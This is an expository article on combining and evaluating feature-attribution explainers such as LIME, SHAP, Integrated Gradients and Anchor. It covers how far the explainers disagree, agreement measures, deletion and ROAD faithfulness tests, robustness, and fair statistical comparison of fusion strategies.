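# Combining feature-attribution methods: union, intersection, weighting and Lasso selection, and how to compare them

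## Feature attributions and how far they disagree

A feature attribution is a list of scores for how much each input feature of a machine-learning model contributed to one of its predictions. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, for example, the attribution might put most of the weight on the applicant's debts and less on their income. People rely on feature attributions because the models that predict best on many tasks, such as deep neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, have too many parameters for anyone to find the reason for a prediction by inspecting them. Methods that explain predictions are called explainers. Dozens exist, and two explainers often give different answers for the same prediction of the same model. One response is explanation fusion, which merges the outputs of several explainers into one, for instance by keeping only the features that all of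 them select or by averaging their scores.

### Four explainers

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model around one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate many altered copies of the input, run the model on each, and fit a linear regression to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The regression coefficients are the attribution. To keep the attribution short, they first choose a fixed number of features with the Lasso, a linear regression whose penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients sets many of them to zero, and then refit using only those features. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model. But the linear regression may fit badly if the model is strongly nonlinear near the input, and a feature that matters there may not matter elsewhere.

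SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payout among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the prediction as the payout. The calculation starts from the base value, which is the model's average prediction, then reveals the features one at a time and records how far each one moves the prediction. Those movements depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders:

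φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of features, S runs over every subset that lacks feature i, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. The scores add up to the prediction minus the base value. Because the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, the general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, estimates the scores from a sample of subsets by weighted regression. This method closely resembles LIME, but Lundberg and Lee show that the regression must use one particular set of weights to recover Shapley values, and that LIME's usual settings don't recover them.

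Integrated Gradients applies to models with a gradient, chiefly neural networks. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, pick a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, and move in a straight line from there to the actual input x. At each point the gradient gives the rate at which the output F changes with each feature, and the score accumulates that rate along the way:

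IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

These scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). In practice 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are enough to approximate the integral.

Anchor produces a rule instead of scores. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) look for a set of conditions that is enough to keep the model's prediction nearly always the same. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the pair of words "not" and "bad". When both are present, the model nearly always predicts positive sentiment, whatever happens to the other words. The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, testing candidates on altered inputs, until the rule's confidence very probably exceeds a threshold (0.95 in their experiments). Confidence, which they call precision, is the share of inputs satisfying the rule to which the model gives the rule's class. Among rules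 that pass, they prefer the one with the largest rule coverage, the share of instances that satisfy its conditions. Because Anchor gives no scores, *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) constructs them, scoring each feature by the share of data samples that fall outside the range the rule sets for it.

### Scores, rankings and top-k sets

Sorting the scores by absolute size gives a ranking, and keeping the first k features gives the top-k set. The ranking omits how far apart the scores are, and the top-k set also omits the order. In an invented example, three explainers score eight features, A to H. The features truly relevant to the prediction are A, B, C and D, though nobody would know this for a real black-box model.

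| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | Top-4 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer 1 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | {A, B, C, E} |
| Explainer 2 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.02 | {A, C, D, F} |
| Explainer 3 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.02 | {A, B, E, G} |

Explainer 1's top-4 set includes C, at 0.12, but excludes D, at 0.08. The two differ by only 0.04, which is less than the difference between A and B.

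An attribution for one prediction also differs from an importance ranking for a whole model. The usual way to get a whole-model ranking from SHAP is to average the absolute scores over many inputs, which discards their signs. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) examined a credit-default model in which applicant income ranked third. Income's score had its more common sign for only 53% of the 100 applicants they explained, so income raised the predicted risk for about half of them and lowered it for the rest. A rejected applicant could not learn from the ranking whether income had raised or lowered their own predicted risk.

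### Why explainers differ without a coding error

Explainers measure different quantities. For example, in a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee's formula makes the SHAP score for an applicant's income the slope for income times the difference between that income and the average. If the applicant's income is exactly average, the score is zero. LIME, if it treats income as a continuous number, returns the slope itself, up to a change of scale, and the slope may be steep. SHAP's zero means that this applicant's income did not move the prediction away from the average prediction, while LIME's slope means that a change in income would move it.

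Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight line between these points, x₁ is always the smaller of the two, so only x₁ has a nonzero gradient, and Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change of 1 to it. The Shapley calculation switches the features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time and averages over both orders. If x₁ is switched first, the minimum stays at 0 until x₂ is switched, so the change is attributed to x₂. If x₂ is switched first, the change is attributed to x₁. Each feature therefore has an average attribution of one half. Although they were proposing Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective".

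Shapley-based methods also differ in how they replace a feature that is "absent". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, treat this as often the most consequential choice in these methods. The interventional version fills in absent features with reference values regardless of the known ones, so it may evaluate the model on a 19-year-old with forty years of employment. The conditional version uses only values consistent with the known features. The two versions give the same result only when the features are independent, which they rarely are in real tabular data. Two teams can therefore report different "SHAP values" for the same prediction.

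Random sampling also adds noise to attributions. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, explained the same 120 predictions of a random forest on census data several times, changing only the random seed. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME, where 1 means an identical order. The top three features were typically the same in both runs, and noise of that size could not account for the larger gaps between explainers described below. Patel used 1,500 feature subsets with 40 reference rows for KernelSHAP and 5,000 altered copies for LIME; smaller samples would normally give noisier results.

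### Six measures of agreement

In Patel's set-up, SHAP scores are in units of probability, while LIME scores are slopes per standard deviation of the feature, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 24 of whom said that scores from different explainers are not directly comparable. The data scientists look instead at which features come top, in what order and with what sign, and Krishna and colleagues based six measures on those answers.

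Feature agreement is the number of features that appear in both top-k sets, divided by k. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it holds the same rank in both lists, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed-rank agreement only if both match. All four run from 0 to 1. Rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement instead compare all features, or any group the user cares about. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which without ties equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. It runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explainers put in the same order.

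In the invented example, explainers 1 and 2 share A and C, so their feature agreement is 2/4. Explainers 1 and 3 share A, B and E, and explainers 2 and 3 share only A.

| Measure | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement, k = 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Rank agreement, k = 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Rank correlation, all features | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Pairwise rank agreement, all features | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.61 |

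Every score is positive, so the two measures that involve signs add no information here. Explainers 1 and 3 agree best on every measure except rank agreement, which is zero because A and B swap places and E moves down by one. Rank agreement can therefore be low even when two lists are nearly identical.

The agreement scores also need to be compared with chance. Two random sets of four features out of eight share two on average, so chance alone would give a feature agreement of 0.50. For pairwise rank agreement, the chance level is always 0.5, which makes the 0.61 between explainers 2 and 3 rather poor. High agreement is not evidence that the attributions are correct. Part of the high score for explainers 1 and 3 comes from E, which is irrelevant.

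### How much disagreement studies find

Of the 25 data scientists in the 2022 interviews, 21 had often run into explainers that disagreed. Krishna and colleagues then applied their measures to six explainers. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a seven-feature dataset about criminal reoffending, they compared the explainers' top five features. Feature agreement was higher than most of the other measures, as expected, since any two sets of five out of seven features share at least three. On news texts, where every word is a feature, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of explainers. On images, the result depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole patches of an image and had a feature agreement of 0.95. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, scored single pixels and had a rank correlation of 0.001.

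Pratama and Tseng also found partial agreement in their credit-risk study of August 2026, which compared whole-model rankings of 17 features. SHAP and LIME shared 8 of their top 10 features, but two random top-10 lists from 17 features would share 5.9 on average, and eight or more about one time in twenty. The order matched less well. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.43 on the eight shared features (p = 0.18), with 20 pairs in the same order and 8 reversed. Eight features are too few to distinguish a tau of that size from chance, so the result does not show that the orders are unrelated. The calculation also leaves out features that appear in only one top-10 list, including the one with the worst mismatch, outright home ownership, which LIME ranks first and SHAP eleventh.

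Sometimes the cause of a disagreement can be identified. In *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, Kishore and Navaneethan (2026) found that high blood pressure, one of 12 features in a diabetes model, ranked 1st by SHAP, 8th by LIME and 12th by permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values across the test data and measures the loss of accuracy. They argue that related features, such as high cholesterol, carry much of the same information, so the model loses little accuracy when one of them is shuffled, while SHAP gives the feature credit for its combinations with the others. This explanation is plausible, but their summary statistics are less reliable. They report a correlation of 0.24 between SHAP and LIME with a p-value of 0.74, but that correlation across 12 features would give a p-value of about 0.45. In their introduction,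 they also give 0.11 as the highest correlation between any two methods, which contradicts their results table.

How far attributions disagree depends on the model as well as the explainers. Ay Gul (2026), in *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models*, trained four classifiers to infer gaze direction from electrical signals around the eyes. All four were almost perfectly accurate. The rank correlation between SHAP and LIME over 31 features was 0.83 for a random forest and 0.81 and 0.72 for two boosted ensembles, but only 0.24 for a single decision tree. Ay Gul attributes this to less stable explanations for the single tree. Another possible reason is that the tree relied on a few features, which would leave many of the others with scores near zero and an almost arbitrary order. The study also compares SHAP averages over many samples with LIME explanations of selected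 ones, so the absolute correlations are little guide to how far the methods agree on single predictions.

Training can also reduce disagreement. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks with a penalty for disagreement between plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. On California housing data, pairwise rank agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME rose from 56%, close to the chance level, to 79%, although neither method was in the penalty. The networks lost some accuracy, and the method requires retraining the model.

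Most users of explainers have a finished model and two conflicting lists of feature attributions. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite explainer, or did not know how to decide.

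## How to judge a combined explanation

Anyone who merges two conflicting attributions needs a way to tell whether the result is better than either original. Nobody knows the correct attribution for a real black-box model, so researchers test for properties that a good one should have. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) names high faithfulness (the explanation matches what the model does when its inputs change), low sensitivity (the explanation changes little when the input changes slightly) and low complexity (the explanation concentrates on a few features). Each property has several measures, and they often disagree. Researchers who pick a measure after seeing the results can make many strategies look best, so they need to choose it before comparing them.

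### Deletion tests

A deletion test removes features in order of importance and records the model's output. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes the version for images, called pixel flipping. At step k, the evaluator replaces the pixel with the k-th highest score by zero or a random value and runs the model again. If the explanation is faithful, the output for the predicted class should fall quickly. Averaging the output over the steps gives the deletion score, which is roughly the area under the curve:

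Deletion = 1/(K + 1) × Σ from k = 0 to K of f(x with its top k features replaced)

In a deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked features first, a smaller area under the output curve is better. An insertion test starts from an empty input and restores the highest-ranked features first, so a larger area is better. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) adds a second deletion run that removes the least relevant regions first. The output should then stay high until near the end, and the score is the area between the two deletion curves.

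Deletion tests use only the order of the features, so they work for strategies that return a ranking without scores. Some strategies, such as intersection, return only a set. Two common measures for sets are comprehensiveness, which is the drop in output when the set is removed, and sufficiency, which is the drop when everything except the set is removed. A good set has high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency score close to zero.

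Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree about the same explanation. Suppose a model rejects any loan applicant who has high debts or a low income, and an applicant has both. The explanation "high debts" has a perfect sufficiency score, because the debts alone would lead to a rejection. Its comprehensiveness is zero, because the low income would still lead to a rejection without the debts. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third measure, infidelity, can each reverse another's ranking of the same two explanations. They argue that none of them is the correct measure in general, and that the choice depends on what people will take the explanation to claim. For example, "high debts" would mislead an applicant who wants to know what to change before applying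 again, despite its perfect sufficiency score.

### Infidelity and faithfulness correlation

Infidelity tests the scores themselves. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, change the input by a random amount I, use the attribution φ to predict the change in output, and average the squared error:

INFD = E over I of [ Iᵀφ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) ]²

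Here each score acts as a slope. SHAP and Integrated Gradients return contributions in units of the output, so for them the evaluator removes a random set of features S and compares the sum of their scores with the actual drop:

INFD = E over S of [ Σ over i in S of φᵢ − ( f(x) − f(x without S) ) ]²

The function min(x₁, x₂) from the previous section makes a small example. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gave the scores (1, 0) and Shapley values gave (0.5, 0.5), so their plain mean is (0.75, 0.25). Removing either feature, or both, sets the minimum to 0, so the actual drop is always 1. With equal weight on the three possible removals, the predicted drops and infidelities are:

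| Removed | Actual drop | Integrated Gradients | Shapley | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Infidelity | | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.208 |

The combined explanation has lower infidelity than Integrated Gradients but higher infidelity than Shapley. The lowest infidelity any pair of scores can reach here is 0.111, for (2/3, 2/3). Those scores add up to 4/3 although the output changed by only 1, so the attribution with the lowest infidelity is not a valid division of the prediction.

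The ranking also depends on which removals the evaluator tests. If the test removed only x₁, Integrated Gradients would have an infidelity of zero and rank first. Yeh and colleagues show that each way of changing the input has its own optimal explanation. The plain gradient is optimal for tiny changes to one feature at a time, and Shapley values are optimal for a particular weighting of feature subsets. Deletion tests on language models can also favor one explainer. Value Zeroing scores a token by zeroing it out and measuring the effect. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that this method should in theory be unbeatable on a test that measures the drop in probability, since the test measures nearly the same thing. The study instead counts how often the predicted class flips, removing 5% of the tokens at each of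 20 steps.

Faithfulness correlation replaces the squared error with the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual drops. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026), for example, computes it from 100 random subsets, each with about 5% of the values in an image. Doubling every score changes the infidelity but not the correlation. This difference matters for combined explanations because most strategies rescale the scores before combining them. The correlation is undefined in the example above because all the actual drops are equal.

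Measures often conflict in practice. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found strong disagreement in how faithfulness and other measures ranked explainers, and changing the model architecture, data type or dataset did not substantially affect this disagreement. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the measures will agree on their own data.

### The objection that deletion creates unnatural inputs

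An image with a third of its pixels painted grey looks like nothing in the training data. If the model's output falls, the unfamiliar grey patches may be the cause, and the fall is then only weak evidence that the covered pixels mattered.

In remove-and-retrain (ROAR), the evaluator deletes the top-ranked features from the whole dataset, trains a new model on what is left, and checks whether accuracy falls further than after random deletion. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests because the new model has seen inputs with missing features. ROAR requires a new training run for each explainer and each share of features deleted.

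Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) identified a flaw in ROAR too, in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. If the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, a good explainer selects pixels on the object's side for deletion, and the retrained model can infer the side from the position of the hole. To measure this leak, they trained a network on the shapes of the deleted regions alone. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reached almost 80% accuracy for one explainer, against 85% for a network given the full images.

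Rong and colleagues proposed remove-and-debias (ROAD), which makes the holes left by deleted pixels hard to see. It fills each one with a weighted average of its neighbours (1/6 for each direct neighbour, 1/12 for each diagonal one) plus a little noise. They ranked eight explainers twice, once deleting the most relevant pixels first and once deleting the least relevant first. Without retraining, the rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.01 when they filled the holes with a fixed value and 0.58 with the new filling. The new filling also made rankings with and without retraining similar (rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two deletion orders), so ROAD skips the retraining and needs less than 1% of ROAR's computing time.

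ROAD has two limits that matter for combined explanations. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that the filling relies on neighbouring pixels being alike, so it works only for images. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) shows that blurring an attribution map, without using the model, improves its ROAD score in most comparisons. Averaging several maps usually smooths them too, so a combined map may score better on ROAD just because it is smoother. A careful evaluator would blur the single explainers' maps to a similar degree before comparing.

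*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most thorough recent evidence on replacement values. They scored more than 15 explainers on over 2,000 photographs and varied only what replaced the deleted pixels, using options such as noise, a constant or a local average. The deletion ranking changed greatly with the replacement. They also prove that this happens for a linear model. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, so Integrated Gradients and several related explainers are optimal. Adding random noise changes the output by an amount that depends only on the weight, so the plain gradient is optimal.

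Insertion rankings were much more stable in their tests, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the model's training data, so the score mostly reflects how the model behaves on strange inputs. Most of the deletion score came from fairly normal images. Using a generative model to fill the holes realistically doesn't solve the problem. If a model recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a generator used to replace the snow will paint more snow. Picard and colleagues propose a replacement image computed separately for each model, designed so that the model's last hidden layer outputs zeros. It removes more information at a given distance from the training data than the usual choices, but there is still a trade-off between removing information and staying close to that data.

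Studies from 2026 still use deletion and insertion, but with more than one type of replacement. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages the results over black, mean-coloured and blurred replacements. Reporting the results for each replacement separately is better than averaging them, because an average can hide that the ranking reverses between replacements. For tabular data, the evaluator can take replacement values from real rows, but that still produces impossible combinations when features are related.

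### Robustness and sparseness

The usual robustness measures add a small change ε to the input and compute how far the attribution moves:

SENS_avg = E over ε of ‖φ(x) − φ(x + ε)‖

SENS_max = max over ‖ε‖ ≤ δ of ‖φ(x) − φ(x + ε)‖

Lower is better for both measures. Evaluators estimate the maximum from a finite sample of changes, so the estimate can't exceed the true maximum and tends to rise as the sample grows. Strategies are comparable only if they use the same number of samples and the same scale, since halving all the scores halves the sensitivity.

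A robust explanation is useful only if it is also faithful. Yeh and colleagues note that the most robust explanation is one that gives the same scores for every input. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *Meta-evaluating stability measures*, tested both sensitivity measures on completely random explanations, and neither measure showed that they were wrong. The choice of ε also matters. Random noise can produce unrealistic inputs, so Pirie, in *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI*, moves each input towards other real examples of the same class. In a test on 50 inputs, each changed 100 times, this method produced inputs closer to the original data than noise did.

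Sparseness is easier to compute. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) divides each absolute score by their sum to get shares pᵢ and computes the entropy −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. The entropy is 0 when one feature has all the weight and ln d when all d features have equal weight. In the eight-feature example, where the maximum is 2.08, the three explainers have entropies of 1.79, 1.83 and 1.83, and their plain mean has 1.91. When all scores are positive and each explainer's scores sum to one, the entropy of the mean is never below the average entropy of the explainers, so averaging makes such explanations less sparse. Whether that is a fault depends on how many features the model uses.

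### The randomisation test

An explanation of a model should change when the model changes. The randomisation test replaces the model's trained weights with random ones, one layer at a time or cumulatively, and recomputes the attribution. If the attribution stays nearly the same, it can't have depended much on what the model learned. A related test retrains the model on data with shuffled labels.

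In Sarpong and Commey's summary of published results, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients pass both tests. Guided backpropagation, which sends only positive signals back through a network, fails both. The summary lists no evidence on LIME or KernelSHAP, and Sarpong and Commey warn that results depend on the implementation, the architecture and the dataset. Passing is necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

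The randomisation test is especially useful alongside a robustness measure. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) reports the sensitivity of seven gradient-based explainers on five image models. Guided backpropagation was the most robust single explainer on three of the four models it could be applied to. A strategy that weights explainers by robustness alone would therefore tend to favour an explainer that fails the randomisation test. An evaluator should run the test on each component as well as on the combined explanation, because the combination may appear to pass even when a component fails. For example, if one of five maps ignores the model's weights and the other four depend on them, the mean of the five will still change when the weights do.

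### Feature precision and recall

When the relevant features are known, the evaluator can check the explanation directly. Feature precision is the share of selected features that are relevant, and feature recall is the share of relevant features that are selected. In the eight-feature example, the relevant features are A, B, C and D.

| | Top-4 set | Relevant features found | Precision | Recall |
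|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer 1 | {A, B, C, E} | A, B, C | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Explainer 2 | {A, C, D, F} | A, C, D | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Explainer 3 | {A, B, E, G} | A, B | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Precision and recall are equal here only because the number of features in each set equals the number of relevant features. Four features picked at random would also have an expected precision of 0.50, so explainer 3 does no better than chance.

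Tests based on known relevance nearly always use synthetic data, and the main objection to them is that the model may not use the features that determine the labels. A researcher may generate labels from features A to D, but the trained model might ignore D and use E, which correlates with D. An explainer that correctly reports E would then score lower. *XAI-Units* (2025) makes this criticism of earlier benchmarks and replaces trained models with handcrafted ones whose behaviour is known. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) keeps a trained model but places geometric shapes on busy backgrounds that carry no information about the class, so the model is unlikely to use anything except the shape.

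Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, build synthetic data in which they can cleanly remove one component, such as the wing of a drawn bird. They take the resulting change in the model's output as that component's true importance. Because the truth comes from the model's own behaviour, this works even for a model that predicts badly. On a tabular task with three features, the plain gradient scored 0.98 for similarity to the truth, where 1 is perfect, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.64 and LIME 0.56. On time series, the best explainer scored 0.52 and KernelSHAP 0.007. On black-and-white images, none scored above 0.38.

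Their reply deals with the gap between data and model, but removing components one at a time misses their combined effects. For the applicant with high debts and a low income, removing either one changes nothing, so both would get a true importance of zero. For min(x₁, x₂), each would get the full change of 1. This "truth" is itself one kind of attribution, so explainers that compute something similar have an advantage. Synthetic data may also be simpler than real data, as Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti accept. Results on synthetic data are therefore best read alongside faithfulness tests on real models.

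### Three meanings of coverage

Authors use "coverage" to mean feature recall, rule coverage (the share of instances that satisfy a rule's conditions) or the explained ratio (the share of instances for which a method returns any explanation). The explained ratio can be below one if the method rejects rules with low confidence or if an intersection is empty.

Suppose a method explains a model's decisions on 100 loan applicants with rules, and returns only rules with a confidence of at least 0.95. Features A to D are relevant. If the method may use only feature A, it finds two such rules, each satisfied by 30 different applicants. If it may use A, B and C together, it finds nine, each satisfied by 10 different applicants.

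| | Rules on A | Rules on A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Feature recall | 1/4 = 0.25 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Rule coverage, per rule | 30/100 = 0.30 | 10/100 = 0.10 |
| Explained ratio | 60/100 = 0.60 | 90/100 = 0.90 |

The longer rules raise two kinds of coverage and lower the other by two thirds, so "improved coverage" alone could describe either result in a paper.

### A fair comparison

Strategies should select the same number of features when they are compared, because the number selected affects the scores. Explainer 1, for example, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5 with its top two features, but a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1 with its top five. Comprehensiveness also usually rises with the number of features, because removing more of them tends to lower the model's output further. Comparing a union with an intersection without matching their sizes therefore mostly compares a large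 set with a small one.

The baselines should include a random ranking, the plain mean and the best single explainer. The random ranking shows how much of a score comes from chance, and the plain mean shows whether a more elaborate strategy improves results enough to justify its complexity. The best single explainer is the hardest baseline to beat and the most important, because a practitioner could use it instead of a combination. Some studies set a much lower standard. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* mainly aims for the combined explanation to avoid the worst score on any measure, which a strategy could achieve by coming second to last on all of them.

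Beating the average explainer is also a low bar, because for some measures it follows from arithmetic. Decker and colleagues prove that for infidelity, and for average sensitivity with squared distances, an average with convex weights w (non-negative and adding up to one) satisfies

Q(combined) = Σ wᵢ Q(explainer i) − (weighted average squared distance between the explainers and the combination)

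where Q is the measure and lower is better. The subtracted term is never negative, so the combination always does at least as well as the weighted average of its parts, even if every part is poor. In the min(x₁, x₂) example, the two infidelities average 0.25 and the term is 0.042, which gives the 0.208 in the table. The Shapley attribution still had 0.167. The same happened on real models: the plain mean of seven explainers was less robust than guided backpropagation on three of the four image models that had it.

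Weights chosen to minimise the measure can't do worse than the best single explainer on the samples used for fitting, because putting all the weight on that explainer is one of the options. This guarantee doesn't hold exactly on new samples, so the evaluator has to score the weights on samples that weren't used to fit them. Decker and colleagues fitted their weights on 50 random changes to each input and scored them on 200 new ones. This guards against fitting the noise in the 50, but the weights are still tuned to the measure. Their tests on measures they had not optimised, including ROAD, are stronger evidence.

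The highest-scoring strategy may also owe its lead to luck. Suppose ten strategies each have a true score of 0.50, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the ten measured scores will be about 0.58 on average, but the strategy that achieved it will score about 0.50 on fresh data. Choosing the strategy on one set of inputs and reporting its score on another avoids this error. The best single explainer should be chosen the same way, because picking it on the test data would inflate its score too. Choosing among settings for the evaluation measure can cause the same kind of error. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) shows that settings that look harmless can substantially change outcomes across several datasets and explainers.

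Differences that remain need a significance test, ideally with whole datasets as the units. A thousand explanations of one model on one dataset are not independent trials of a strategy, because they share that model's peculiarities. The tests should be paired, comparing strategies on the same datasets and models, since some datasets are harder than others for every strategy. Many studies do less than this. For example, *AGOP-IxG* (2026) reports four random seeds and leaves significance tests to later work, suggesting the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ignores pairing.

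For two strategies, the paired version is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It takes the difference between the two scores on each dataset, ranks the differences by size, and compares the total rank of the positive differences with that of the negative ones. With five datasets, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2⁵ = 0.063, which occurs when one strategy wins on all five. With six datasets the minimum is 0.031, so a study needs at least six for this test to reach the usual 5% level.

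For three or more strategies, the Friedman test ranks them within each dataset and checks whether their average ranks R differ by more than chance would produce. With k strategies and N datasets, the statistic is

χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × [ Σ Rⱼ² − k(k + 1)²/4 ]

If the result is significant, the Nemenyi test can show which pairs differ. Two strategies differ significantly if their average ranks are at least q × √(k(k + 1)/(6N)) apart, where k is the number of strategies, N is the number of datasets, and q depends on k. For six strategies at the 5% level, q is 2.85, so the required gap is 2.38 ranks out of a possible 5 with ten datasets, and 1.38 with thirty.

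## Preparing attributions so that they can be combined

Before combining two attributions, analysts have to make sure that both explain the same model output relative to the same baseline, and that both use the same units, sign convention and scale. For example, the mean of a score for the probability of rejection and a score for the log-odds of approval describes neither quantity.

### The same model, output and baseline

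All explainers should explain the same trained model, the same prediction and the same output. Software defaults often differ in which output they explain. For a boosted-tree classifier, the usual SHAP software explains the log-odds, while LIME explains the probability. This matters even when both refer to the same class. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, used Integrated Gradients to explain the same generated token through its logit (the raw score that the model converts to a probability), its log-probability and its probability. The rank correlations between the attributions were only 0.47 to 0.62. One likely reason is that a token's logit does not depend on the scores of competing tokens. A word in the prompt that raises every token's logit equally gets a high attribution for the logit but zero for the probability.

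With two classes, the probabilities sum to one, so the contributions to one class are the negatives of the contributions to the other. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) use this in *Beyond single-model XAI*, where they average explanations of three different models. If one model predicts the opposite class, they first reverse the signs of its scores. With three or more classes, reversing the signs doesn't work, so the analyst has to rerun the explainer on the chosen class.

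The choice of baseline can also change an attribution's sign. In a linear model, Integrated Gradients scores a feature as its slope times the difference between its value and the baseline. Suppose higher income makes approval more likely and an applicant earns 40,000. The income score is positive against a baseline of zero and negative against an average income of 50,000. Averaging the two gives the score for a baseline of 25,000, which neither score used. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work in which zero and mean baselines gave opposite signs for most features of the same input.

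Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, chose baselines by experiment for models that read scanned documents. They replaced between 10% and 80% of the words or image patches with each candidate value and kept the candidate that reduced the model's performance least. They argue that since every candidate removes information, a larger loss probably comes from unnatural inputs. This procedure gives the explainers a common baseline, but it doesn't show which baseline is right, because the candidate with the smallest loss may be the one that removes the least information.

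### Common units

Integrated Gradients may score pixels while LIME scores patches, so the analyst has to convert both to one list of features, usually the coarser one. The same problem arises in text, because language models split many words into several tokens. Suppose one word has three tokens with scores of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, and another word has a single token with a score of 0.35. The rule for pooling tokens decides which word ranks higher:

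| Pooling rule | Three-token word | One-token word |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Mean | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Maximum | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Square root of summed squares | 0.37 | 0.35 |

*Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) sums the SHAP values of each word's parts, so the word scores still add up to the same total. *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the maximum. Saifullah and colleagues in effect take the mean, because they multiply each group's sum by the size of the smallest group divided by the size of that group. This stops long words and large patches from ranking high just because they have more parts, but the scores no longer add up to the change in the prediction. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares the mean with the root of summed squares for pooling the many numbers that represent each word inside a model. The root is never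 negative, so it loses the sign. For SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the sum is the natural choice because it estimates what the whole word contributed.

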